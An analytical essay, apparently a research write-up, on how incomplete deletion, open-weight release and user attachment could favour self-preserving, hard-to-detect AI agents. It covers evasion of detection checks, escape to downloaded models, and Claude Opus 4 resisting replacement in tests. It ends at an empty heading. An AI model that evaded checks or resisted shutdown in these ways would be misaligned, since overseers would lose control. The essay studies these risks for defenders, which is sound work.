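Nobody appears to have documented incomplete deletion leaving behind language-model agents that are harder to delete. The nearest case is in Avida, where digital organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during a test that would otherwise have deleted them.

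### When hard-to-detect agents do not take over

The sweeps don't make the population harder to delete if the survivors were hard to find for a reason their copies don't inherit, such as running on a badly monitored server. After the population regrows, the next sweep deletes about 99% of it again. Some bacteria also escape temporarily without a mutation. *Coexist or eliminate?* describes gut bacteria that randomly switch whole surface structures on and off, which could let them evade antibodies that bind to those structures.

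Evasion can also slow copying. Suppose the number of ordinary agents grows at a rate of 0.7 a week between sweeps, and the number of hard-to-detect agents at only 0.3. The outcome then depends on how often the company sweeps. The middle columns show how the number of each type changes over one cycle of growth and deletion.

| Weeks between sweeps | Ordinary | Hard to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
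| 2 | × 0.04 | × 0.91 | Both die out |
| 4 | × 0.16 | × 1.7 | Only the hard-to-detect type lasts |
| 8 | × 2.7 | × 5.5 | Both grow, and the hard-to-detect type gains share |
| 12 | × 44 | × 18 | Both grow, and the ordinary type gains share |

So even if hard-to-detect agents grow much more slowly, that doesn't by itself protect the company. Ordinary agents gain share only when sweeps are too rare to control either type. But the slower growth does make frequent sweeps more effective. Without it, hard-to-detect agents would grow at 0.7 a week and double in number every two-week cycle, even though each sweep deletes half of them.

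Doctors would like to exploit the drawbacks of resistance. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and researchers can "train" them by letting them evolve alongside the bacteria. According to *Combining Evolutionary Steering and Coevolutionary Phage Training to Generate Predictable Phage-Antibiotic Synergy*, this can push bacteria towards forms of resistance that make them more sensitive to antibiotics. A company could try something similar with two checks on its agents, if avoiding one check made agents easier for the other to find.

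The disadvantage may not last, however. *Evolution-guided phage therapy for antimicrobial-resistant Acinetobacter baumannii* cites a decontamination system in which resistance appeared within 24 hours. The bacteria at first grew 15–20% more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant at 24 hours. *Antibiotic resistance increases evolvability and maximizes opportunities across fitness landscapes* notes that many resistant strains stay resistant after the drug is gone. So if a company paused its sweeps and waited for agents to become easy to find again, they might stay hard to find.

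Gentler measures don't avoid the problem either. *Recognition–decision–execution* notes that drug doses too low to stop bacteria from growing can still select for resistance, and that intense bursts of treatment can amplify small survival advantages. *Understanding and translating evolutionary adaptations in animals exposed to contaminated diets* states that any treatment that changes how well a pathogen survives applies selection pressure.

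### Several checks at once

Combined treatments work because a mutation that defeats one of them is usually not enough to survive the others. *Coexist or eliminate?* explains that bacteria would need simultaneous mutations at every targeted site to escape a mixture of antibodies aimed at different sites. This may slow the development of resistance.

The company could likewise add a second check that finds 99% of both types. An ordinary agent's chance of surviving a sweep then falls to 1 in 10,000, and a hard-to-detect agent's to 1 in 200. The hard-to-detect type is still 50 times as likely to survive, but selection has very few agents left to act on. After one sweep, about 100 ordinary agents remain, and there is a 61% chance that every hard-to-detect agent is gone. After two sweeps, there is a 99% chance that no agents of either type are left.

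The checks have to run together from the start. If 1 agent in 10,000 evades each check, and the two traits are independent, only 1 in 100 million evades both, so a population of a million probably contains none. But if the company uses one check until almost every agent evades it, and adds the other only after the population has grown back to a million, about 100 agents will already evade both.

Agents that copy their own text files still need a host, a model provider and money, and *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests cutting off each of these. Defenders could also exploit security flaws in the agents' software. These measures are independent only if a trait that hides an agent from one doesn't also hide it from another.

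In medicine, *Resistance potentiators* says that combined treatment reduces the emergence of resistance, but it considers resistance inevitable and expects drugs that interfere with its evolution to delay it rather than prevent it. For the company, a delay could be enough if it removes the last agent in the meantime. eggsyntax similarly thinks that people might suppress self-copying agents early on, at least for a while, but that this could become much harder or even impossible once the agents start to evolve.

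### Emotet and TrickBot

Large clean-ups of malicious software have sometimes had only short-lived effects. Emotet began in 2014 as a program that targeted bank accounts. Its operators later sold other criminals access to the computers it had infected. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over its network of several hundred servers and redirected the infected machines to servers under police control (Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021)). The US Justice Department put the number of victim machines at more than 1.6 million (cited in Trend Micro's *Emotet One Month After the Takedown*).

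That April, German police used the captured servers to send a module that uninstalled Emotet, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021). But *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reports signs of new activity on 15 November, less than ten months after the takedown.

Emotet probably returned through new installations rather than regrowth from surviving copies. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that TrickBot, another network of hijacked computers, was installing Emotet on machines TrickBot had already infected. Emotet would have come back even if the police had removed every old copy, because people who could release it again were still at work. Its return is good evidence that takedowns wear off, but not that deletion selected for copies that were harder to remove.

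The TrickBot malware is a closer match for incomplete deletion. In October 2020, a joint operation took down 94% of its core servers. Over the next 11 months, Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point found more than 140,000 victims, and in three of those months TrickBot was the most common malware on their list. However, the 94% refers to servers, not infected machines, and the operators may have set up new servers. Even if the remaining 6% kept the network going, those servers may have survived by chance rather than because they were harder to take down.

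The takedown kept Emotet inactive for most of a year, and Cisco Talos found that when it returned, its campaigns were at first smaller than before. An analyst told SiliconANGLE (2021) that takedowns often halt such operations for a while but don't usually have permanent effects.

### Is malware a good guide to AI agents?

Boudry calls computer viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment" in self-propagating software. They have been spreading since the 1980s, and neither attackers nor defenders have won decisively. Boudry argues that a new virus may have the advantage at first, but that defenders adapt long before it reaches every computer. He expects a similar arms race with escaped AI agents, in which people use obedient AI systems to hunt them down.

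A permanent arms race is compatible with the argument that incomplete deletion favours evasion. Boudry thinks it would probably be very hard to eliminate agents that evade deletion, but he disputes that this would lead to catastrophe. The malware record gives his view some support, but it covers a short period. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, there would still be a 13% chance of getting through 40 years without one.

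The record also comes mostly from programs that can't work out how to respond to a clean-up. Some change their own code automatically, but people usually design the important improvements. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that language-model agents can solve problems individually while selection also acts on the population. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research likewise warns that evolving AI could improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. A mathematical model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* suggests that this would be faster. In the model, populations adapt faster when they inherit learned improvements, and faster still when agents also help generate and select new variants, but only if learning is effective enough.

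An agent might not learn much from a sweep. Deleted agents learn nothing, and after the first sweep in the example, 99.5% of the survivors are ordinary agents that survived by chance. An agent that imitated whatever most survivors had in common would probably be no harder to find. It could learn much more if it could read the detection rules or repeatedly test behavior against them, so the company has good reason to prevent agents from accessing the rules.

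Planning is a bigger threat to combined checks, because an agent that knows about both checks can look for a way around both. If 1 agent in 10,000 succeeded, a population of a million would contain 100 such agents, whereas without planning it would probably contain none. But agents that run on the same model may come up with similar plans, so defenders could run that model in a closed test and prepare for what it tries.

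Boudry makes an exception for a "fast takeoff", in which a rogue AI with a slight advantage improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond. He thinks this is very implausible, since parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. But parasites and predators mostly adapt through mutation and selection, so they are weak evidence about an opponent that can plan. Boudry acknowledges one counterexample, that prehistoric humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but he answers that escaped AI systems would have to compete with well-behaved AI systems, not with "large and dumb animals". That answer works only if the defenders' systems are about as capable as the escaped ones and can reach the machines the escaped ones run on.

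## What changes when model weights are released openly?

A company that serves a model from its own computers can stop an agent by refusing its requests. In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, and permanently gives up this power. Release removes some of the ways to stop an agent, and gives agents an alternative when a provider cuts them off. It doesn't start any agents or, by itself, favour those that preserve themselves.

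### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer can take down its download page, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove the model files. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these removals are a significant barrier for casual users, but determined people can still get the model if someone has saved a copy or uploaded it elsewhere.

Every copy is identical to the original, so the model survives as long as one copy does. Suppose 10,000 people download a model, and each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of still having the file in ten years. On average, ten copies will remain, and if the chances are independent, the chance that none remains is about 1 in 22,000.

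A developer can withdraw the licence for released weights, but this only changes what people may lawfully do with them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". A closed model's weights can become public at any time, if the company or a thief publishes them. As of December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* had identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

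### Stored copies and running agents

A weight file can run as an agent only with a scaffold, a powerful enough machine and someone or something to pay for both. Copies that are only stored don't add to the number of running agents. Download counts are also a poor guide to that number, since one person may download a file several times and never run it.

Stored copies of the weights let people restart a model after every running agent has been deleted, but the model restarts as its developer released it. Each copy exactly preserves any disposition that training put in the weights, such as a tendency to renew a server lease. If an agent instead renews its lease because of a note in its memory, deleting every running agent and every backup of the note removes the habit, even if many people still have the weights.

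The hardware needed for a given level of ability also becomes cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

### Which ways to stop an agent remain?

| Way to stop an agent | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse its requests | The provider can do this | Only companies that rent out the model can, and the agent may go elsewhere |
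| Change the model | The provider can change it for everyone | Each operator decides whether to update |
| Retire the model | Stops every agent that depends on it | Ends only the developer's own service |
| Shut down its server | The host can do this | No change |
| Cut off its money | Banks and payment companies can do this | No change |
| Seize or unplug the hardware | Possible if someone finds it | No change, but there may be more machines to find |
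| Use the law | One order to the provider can reach every agent | Authorities must pursue hosts and owners separately |

One of these losses can also benefit users. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open-weight models give users a dependable base that providers can't change or retire. A hospital can therefore keep using a tool it relies on, but the provider also can't withdraw the model from an agent whose owner has lost control of it.

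If a developer discovers that its model often resists shutdown, it can train a version that resists less. The developer can switch every user of a closed model to the new version overnight, but with an open model it can only publish the new version and hope that operators install it, and an agent that has escaped its operator has nobody to do so.

Retirement also limits how long selection can act. The slow type in the earlier calculation needed 276 weeks to reach half the fleet, so it never becomes common if its advantage depends on a closed model that the provider retires after a year. An open model could remain available for all 276 weeks, although its users may have moved to a better one by then.

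Hugging Face still has some control over what people find. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) calls the site a potentially influential "chokepoint" for AI policy. But removing a model works best before many people have downloaded it.

### The same agent on a downloaded model

In an earlier example, each unauthorised agent made 0.1 copies a day and people deleted each one at a rate of 0.2 a day, so R was 0.5. Suppose the deletion rate is made up of the model's provider cutting agents off at 0.12 a day, hosts shutting them down at 0.05, and their payments failing at 0.03.

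An agent that switches to an open-weight model could rent the model from companies that host it, or download it and run it on its own machine. Hosting companies can also cut the agent off, but the agent can move from one to another, so suppose that cutoffs stop it at a rate of only 0.04 a day.

| Model | Copies per day | Deletion rate per day | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, from one provider | 0.10 | 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.20 | 0.5 |
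| Open, rented | 0.10 | 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Downloaded, suitable machines easy to get | 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 | 1.25 |
| Downloaded, suitable machines hard to get | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 | 0.63 |

R rises above 1 only in the third row. In that row, 80% of lineages still die out by chance, but the average number of copies doubles every 35 days. Hosts could bring R down to 0.91 by shutting agents down at a rate of 0.08 a day instead of 0.05.

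The closed model's provider could withdraw the model and stop every agent in the first row on the same day, but nobody can do that to a downloaded model. The rates don't reflect this difference.

Switching to an open-weight model could also save the agent money. At advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a test using 100 million tokens at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. At those rates, an agent using 10 million tokens a day would pay about $8.50, $4.60 or $0.12 a day. Lower prices would make it easier for an agent to cover its own costs, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did much worse than Opus on long simulated attacks.

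### Does release select for self-preservation?

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are released, whether it stops on command or resists. If release lowers the deletion rate of every agent running on a model by the same amount, none of them gains a selection advantage over the others.

Open release can weaken selection for the ability to hide from a provider's checks. Among agents that depend on the closed provider, an agent that could hide from the provider's checks would lower its deletion rate by up to 0.12 a day. An agent running on a downloaded model faces no such checks, so this ability gives it no advantage.

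But release creates a new advantage for agents that switch to a downloaded model. Suppose that no new agents escape, and that 1% of the unauthorised agents have an instruction in their files to switch if they can, which their copies inherit. If suitable machines are easy to get, the agents with the instruction grow at 0.02 a day while the others shrink at 0.10. The selection advantage is therefore 0.12 a day, and the agents with the instruction make up half the population after about 38 days.

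If suitable machines are hard to get, the numbers of both types of agent fall, but those with the note decline more slowly. They still reach half the population after about 66 days, although their number has fallen by 86% by then. So release can increase the share of self-preserving agents even while their number falls.

The note helps only because the closed provider cuts agents off. If the provider never did, switching would bring no benefit in this example, and it would slow copying where machines were scarce. The note also helps only if the agent still works on the new model.

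### Family trees on Hugging Face

Release also lets people modify weights, which creates the inherited variation that exact copies lack. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides the best evidence on how open models descend from one another. It analyses records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and links models to the "parents" that people fine-tuned, compressed, merged or extended with small add-ons to make them.

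One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite had 18 direct descendants, of which only two had descendants of their own. Some other trees are almost 40 generations deep.

We can't tell from these trees whether R is above 1. In a tree without merges, every model except the founder is the child of exactly one other model. The 147 Granite models therefore have 146 children in total, an average of just under one each. Any large tree would have an average just under one, however fast it was growing.

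Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the models' metadata, which includes their licence, language and task. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, but fine-tuned models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes should have had the opposite effect, because two siblings would differ by two sets of changes and a child and its parent by only one. So the changes tended to go in the same direction.

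| Trait | Change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Differs in 15% of 320,065 pairs, usually shifting from commercial or restrictive terms to looser ones |
| Language | Fewer languages, with a strong shift towards English |
| Task | Differs in 23% of pairs, for example from translation to text generation |
| Documentation | About half as long, and more often generated automatically |

None of these traits concerns self-preservation. Laufer and colleagues did not test how the models behave or compare their weights, and people or upload software can change a licence label without changing the model. Some of the new licences may break the terms of the old ones, which suggests that withdrawing a licence wouldn't stop everyone from using a model.

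The shifts are not evidence of selection either, because a difference between parent and child belongs to the transmission term in the Price equation. Showing selection would require finding that models with looser licences leave more descendants. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that markets and developers' habits drive the shifts.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) looks at downloads instead and finds the opposite trend in licences. The share of downloads going to models with open-use licences is falling, mostly because models whose licences restrict acceptable uses are gaining share. Both results can be true because a few very popular models can account for more downloads than thousands of obscure ones.

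The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' records detects explicit images. It has no way to resist deletion, and it presumably spread because many websites need to filter such images.

Open weights would let researchers test whether models that resist shutdown are copied more. Researchers could give a parent model and hundreds of its descendants the same shutdown test, then check whether the more resistant ones had more descendants or downloads than their siblings. They would need to compare models of similar quality, since people may just be copying the better ones. Even a positive result would be evidence about models, not running agents.

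### How far behind are open models?

An agent can copy a model to another machine only if it can get the weights, so it matters how capable open models are. In Palisade's experiment, Opus 4.6 was good at breaking into machines but had to install a weaker open model on them, whereas an equally capable open model could install itself.

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index and estimates how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. AISI makes a similar comparison for cybersecurity only.

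| Estimate | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI's estimate of the gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and then narrowed, but Epoch's later figure comes from different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3. AISI also warned that open models might not soon match two large advances in closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. In August, The Decoder reported on a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, in which the open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models.

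On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched the older Opus 4.5. So AISI's results don't show that GLM-5.2 could copy itself as often as Opus installed Qwen in Palisade's tests.

Cutting an agent off from a closed model may stop it for only a few months. If the agent's files survive, it may be able to resume once an open model of similar ability is released.

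### The case for release and the policy debate

One benefit of open release is that outside researchers can study why a model resists shutdown, or try to change the internal activity behind it, as in the experiment on a small Qwen model described earlier. A closed model's ordinary interface doesn't allow this. Another benefit is that a few companies can't decide alone which agents everyone else can run.

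Defenders can use open models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

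Old models also become less competitive. An escaped agent that still ran on a 2026 model in 2028 would face defenders using much better ones. This protection is weaker if the agent can switch to each new open model.

Much of the policy debate concerns *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond that from models already available. If agents can already download an equally capable model, another one gives them little more. The first open model that could reliably run an independent agent would matter much more, and withdrawing it later would not remove the copies already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that small increases in risk can build up over many releases, even if each seems acceptable.

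In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared three approaches: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and promoting openness. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA chose monitoring. It advised against restrictions "at this time" but wanted the government to be able to restrict some classes of model later. Such a restriction could prevent new releases but couldn't recall models people had already downloaded.

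The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, accepts that the benefits of openly releasing models too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the risks, but argues that developers should first assess those risks, including what a model could do after someone removes its safeguards. By August, the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reported that the framework did not yet cover open ones.

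*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November, is the most detailed proposal. It recommends full release for low-risk models, restricted or staged release for riskier ones, and no release for models that cross a red line. Z.ai, which releases open-weight models itself, used a staged process for GLM-5.3. It first had selected security partners test the model, then gave more people access through its servers, and finally published the weights. Staging gives defenders time to prepare, but once the weights are published, the release is as permanent as any other.

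The framework's list of risks covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely than closed release does, and they promise to add it to the list if such evidence appears. That fairly describes the evidence on self-preserving agents, since nobody has shown that release made any such agent more common. But release removes the provider's power to cut agents off either way, and if the evidence appears only after a release, the developer can't take the model back.

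Developers therefore need to address a self-preserving disposition before release, using methods that still work after the model is modified. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo safety training, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken it. Filtering the original training data lasts longer. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which filtering prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, filtering works by keeping a model from learning dangerous information, and a model can infer that it needs to keep running even if it never read about this.

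## Can users' attachment keep an AI system running?

People sometimes keep an AI system running because they like it. The best-known case is GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI never released the weights, so when it withdrew the model in August 2025, users couldn't run it themselves. Their only option was to persuade OpenAI to restore it, which it did for about six months.

A warm manner that makes people object to a model's removal counts as a self-preserving disposition in the broad sense.

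### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o without notice. Users flooded Reddit and X with complaints. Within five days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says the reversal came within 24 hours, perhaps referring to the promise to restore the model rather than its actual return.

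On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). It said some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". A petition with more than 20,000 signatures didn't change the decision.

| Date | Change | Who could still use GPT-4o |
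|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT | Developers |
| Within days | OpenAI restores it | Paying ChatGPT users and developers |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT again | Developers |
| 23 October 2026 | The oldest developer version is due to end | Developers using later versions |
| 14 January 2027 | The remaining main versions are due to end | No one, through OpenAI's ordinary service |

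Developers reach the model through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. The last date comes from Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

The campaign seems to have kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six more months, on top of the 15 months since its launch, but attachment may not explain all of that time. According to Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* (2026), OpenAI had decided to retire all its earlier models in August. Yet GPT-4.1 was also available in ChatGPT the following January, and OpenAI removed it on the same day as GPT-4o. The two models also share an API shutdown date. GPT-4.1 had no comparable following, so either the campaign for GPT-4o kept both models available, or OpenAI had other reasons to keep older models for a while.

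Some users also objected to how OpenAI removed the model. In a study described by Clubic, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University examined 1,482 posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. Posts that used words such as "forced" were twice as likely to include claims about rights, consent or autonomy. Several months' notice might have reduced resistance, even among people just as fond of GPT-4o.

Longer survival didn't make GPT-4o common. The writer Adele Lopez cites an estimate that it handled about 65% of ChatGPT queries before August 2025, presumably because most people used whatever model ChatGPT gave them. The later 0.1% figure counts users instead of queries, but that difference can't explain such a large fall. The figure does understate GPT-4o's popularity among people who had a choice. If one in twenty users paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Clubic points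 out that 0.1% of 800 million users is still 800,000 people.

### Why did OpenAI retire it in the end?

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because newer models now offered much of what people had missed. It said that users' feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let people adjust their warmth. So the newer models had some of the qualities people valued in GPT-4o, which made GPT-4o easier to remove. Those qualities did not keep GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT for long either. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1 left on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

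Attachment can also give a company reasons to remove a model. Futurism reports that OpenAI faced several lawsuits over GPT-4o, including claims of wrongful death. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the lawsuits, so we can't tell how much they affected its decision, but the warmth that could have helped keep the model available in August could also have contributed to its removal by February.

The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after its retirement. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a supporter's 7 October proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. If OpenAI agreed, GPT-4o could run for as long as anyone was willing to pay for the machines, even if the company changed its mind again.

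### Personas that users carry elsewhere

Users can also try to preserve a character without its original model. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Lopez describes people who believed they had "awakened" a being in ChatGPT and began posting on its behalf. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas because they write so much about spirals.

Their users spread two kinds of text. A *seed* is a prompt meant to bring out this sort of persona in anyone's chatbot. A *spore* stores information about one persona so that a user can re-create it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they produced such a persona about half the time.

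Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a surge in early April and a decline from August. The vast majority began with GPT-4o. Users often moved their personas to other models afterwards, and the AI frequently seemed to have suggested the move.

Lopez searched by hand through "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit, but doesn't say how many were real cases. Everyone in the sample had chosen to post in public, so the search would have missed people who kept a persona to themselves or tried a seed once and lost interest. This was bound to make spreading look typical. Lopez lists drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group of other Reddit users.

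Later observations suggest that the phenomenon shrank. In the comments on a follow-up post, *Persona Parasitology*, one person reported that when they rechecked their original cases in December, only about half were still active. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk guessed, without analysing any data, that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level.

If half of these pairs of user and persona became inactive every three months, the average pair would last a little over four months. Seeds alone would keep the number of pairs steady only if each pair led, on average, to one new pair in that time. Otherwise the total would depend on models that produce such personas without a seed, much as the number of unauthorised copies in the earlier example depended on new escapes.

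The August decline fits that second possibility, since it began when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model that started most cases. But it doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI restored the model within days for subscribers, who probably included many of its keenest users, and some people may have just got bored.

### Does a persona try to spread?

Lopez considers whether a persona might pursue its own spread, or whether a model might by chance produce a kind of text that people pass on. Users with very different interests posted about the same themes, and many became upset that others had apparently stolen their insights, which supports the first explanation. So does the stated purpose of some of the texts, which is to awaken more personas.

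The shared themes are weak evidence of a plan, though. Most of these users were talking to the same model, and they could read one another's posts. Some users may also have asked for the texts that express a wish to spread. Lopez thinks the most likely explanation is that the harmful patterns are mostly unplanned and that the personas typically mean no harm.

One reader objected that Lopez hardly discusses why people post the texts. The reader argued that helping a conscious being you believe is in trouble is misguided altruism and needs no special explanation. Lopez replied that people's good motives don't determine whether the persona acts as a parasite. Selection depends more on which texts people choose to repost than on whether the persona is a parasite, and the reader is right that predicting those choices requires knowing what the texts make people believe.

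*Persona Parasitology* (2026) argues that the underlying pattern of information is what gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it. A persona could sincerely want nothing but companionship and still belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively. It could also express distress about conversations ending because doing so persuades users to help. On this view, asking a persona what it wants won't reveal whether its pattern tends to spread.

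The post predicts that within about a year, patterns that depend on long private relationships should diverge from those that spread through public posts and become less harmful to their users. It says patterns that spread through future models' training data could be the most harmful, because they need a user only until the text is online. It adds that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these patterns.

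Seeds could meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection while every model stays the same, because people can edit seeds before reposting them and later users can copy the edited version. A commenter objected that these personas don't evolve by natural selection, because training produces them and copying a model's weights introduces no errors. That is a good objection if the weights are what evolves, but it doesn't account for edits to seeds.

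To find out whether the seed prompts that work best leave more descendants, researchers would need dated seeds with a record of which came from which. They could then run each seed in fresh conversations on several models and compare how well it worked with how many descendants it had. To test whether a persona seeks to spread, they could block the route it had suggested, such as posting on Reddit, and see whether it proposed another without being asked.

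### Stored weights and continued access

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

Keeping a model's weights doesn't keep it running. Requests to a model fail once Anthropic retires it, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The promise to keep weights covers popular and unpopular models alike, so it gives none of them an advantage. It does make retirement reversible, and Anthropic hopes to make past models available again at some point. Users could then bring back a model years after it stopped running.

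Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company chose this model partly because it was interesting to study and partly because it was "beloved by many users". Users' attachment therefore helped to keep Opus 3 running, though outsiders cannot tell whether it would have been enough without the research interest.

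The company made no such promise for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. By early December 2026, it had retired seven more from its own API, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.5. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of their Claude services, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be running elsewhere.

Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. It does this partly for safety, because a model with less to lose from retirement may have less reason to resist it. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes did harmful things when it had no acceptable way to object.

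Acting on the interviews could, however, give a new advantage to models that ask to continue. There is little sign of that so far. Opus 3 said it was "at peace" with its retirement and asked mainly for somewhere to publish its thoughts, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was neutral about retiring but asked for more support for users who had grown attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a page of advice for those users.

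### Do later models inherit what people loved?

Users' attachment can favour a trait over many generations of models only if developers keep building that trait into new models. OpenAI did this to some extent after the GPT-4o campaign. It didn't need to copy any weights, because developers can also pass on a trait by responding to feedback.

But a trait can change as it passes from one model to the next. A "Friendly" setting that comes with every new version may attach people to ChatGPT rather than to one model, which would make a model easier to retire. The newer models also didn't reproduce everything about GPT-4o. Futurism quotes a user who complained that GPT-5.2, unlike GPT-4o, wasn't "allowed to say 'I love you'".

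Some users said they would cancel their subscriptions over GPT-4o, which gives OpenAI a reason to build models that people get attached to, but the lawsuits give it a reason not to.

Users could also pass a character on to later models through text they post online. Some of the manifestos Lopez found were explicitly meant to enter those models' training data, and the persona-copying experiment described earlier suggests that training on example conversations can pass on part of a character. But the researchers trained a model on those conversations alone, whereas a few thousand Reddit posts would be a tiny part of a new model's training data. Lopez still advises developers to filter such material out.

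Lopez also worries that future models will learn that the campaign for GPT-4o worked. Such a model could appeal to its users when facing retirement, but that would be reasoned or imitated self-preservation, which wouldn't require any earlier model to have left successors.

GPT-4o and Opus 3 are only two examples, and they are well known because they stayed available. A fairer test would cover every model that the large companies have retired. It would measure users' attachment before each retirement announcement, then check whether the models with the most attached users stayed available longer than others of similar age and cost, and whether their successors inspired as much attachment. GPT-4.1 would count against the idea that attachment keeps models running, since it lasted as long as GPT-4o after August 2025 without a comparable campaign.

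## Does human control over deployment and deletion prevent this selection?

People can prevent selection for self-preserving agents by deciding which agents start, which get copied and which stop, as long as those decisions don't favour agents that are hard to stop. The company that refills its fleet every morning by copying the agents still running makes all of these decisions, yet lingering agents come to outnumber the others.

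If people copy self-preserving and ordinary agents equally often, the self-preserving ones have no advantage as long as people delete them at least as fast. If people copy self-preserving agents more often, they must also delete them faster by the same amount. In the fast case described earlier, the company deletes ordinary agents at a rate of 0.70 a week and lingering ones at 0.20. A perfect test for lingering would close this gap if the company gave it to each agent every two weeks on average and deleted those that failed. If the test instead caught 20% of lingering agents and wrongly failed 5% of ordinary ones, the company would have to test each agent more than three times a week, even assuming that agents can't learn or evolve to pass.

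Control can also fail when operators know about an agent but leave it running, perhaps because stopping it would interrupt payroll or because it costs too little to bother with. Operators may also have lost the ability to stop it, for example because it runs a downloaded model on someone else's server.

Controlling launches is easier than controlling deletion, because starting every new agent from a fixed, clean design, as in the opening example, works even if nobody can recognise a lingering agent. But the company loses anything useful that its agents wrote in their memories, so some companies will probably prefer to copy existing agents.

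### The domestication argument

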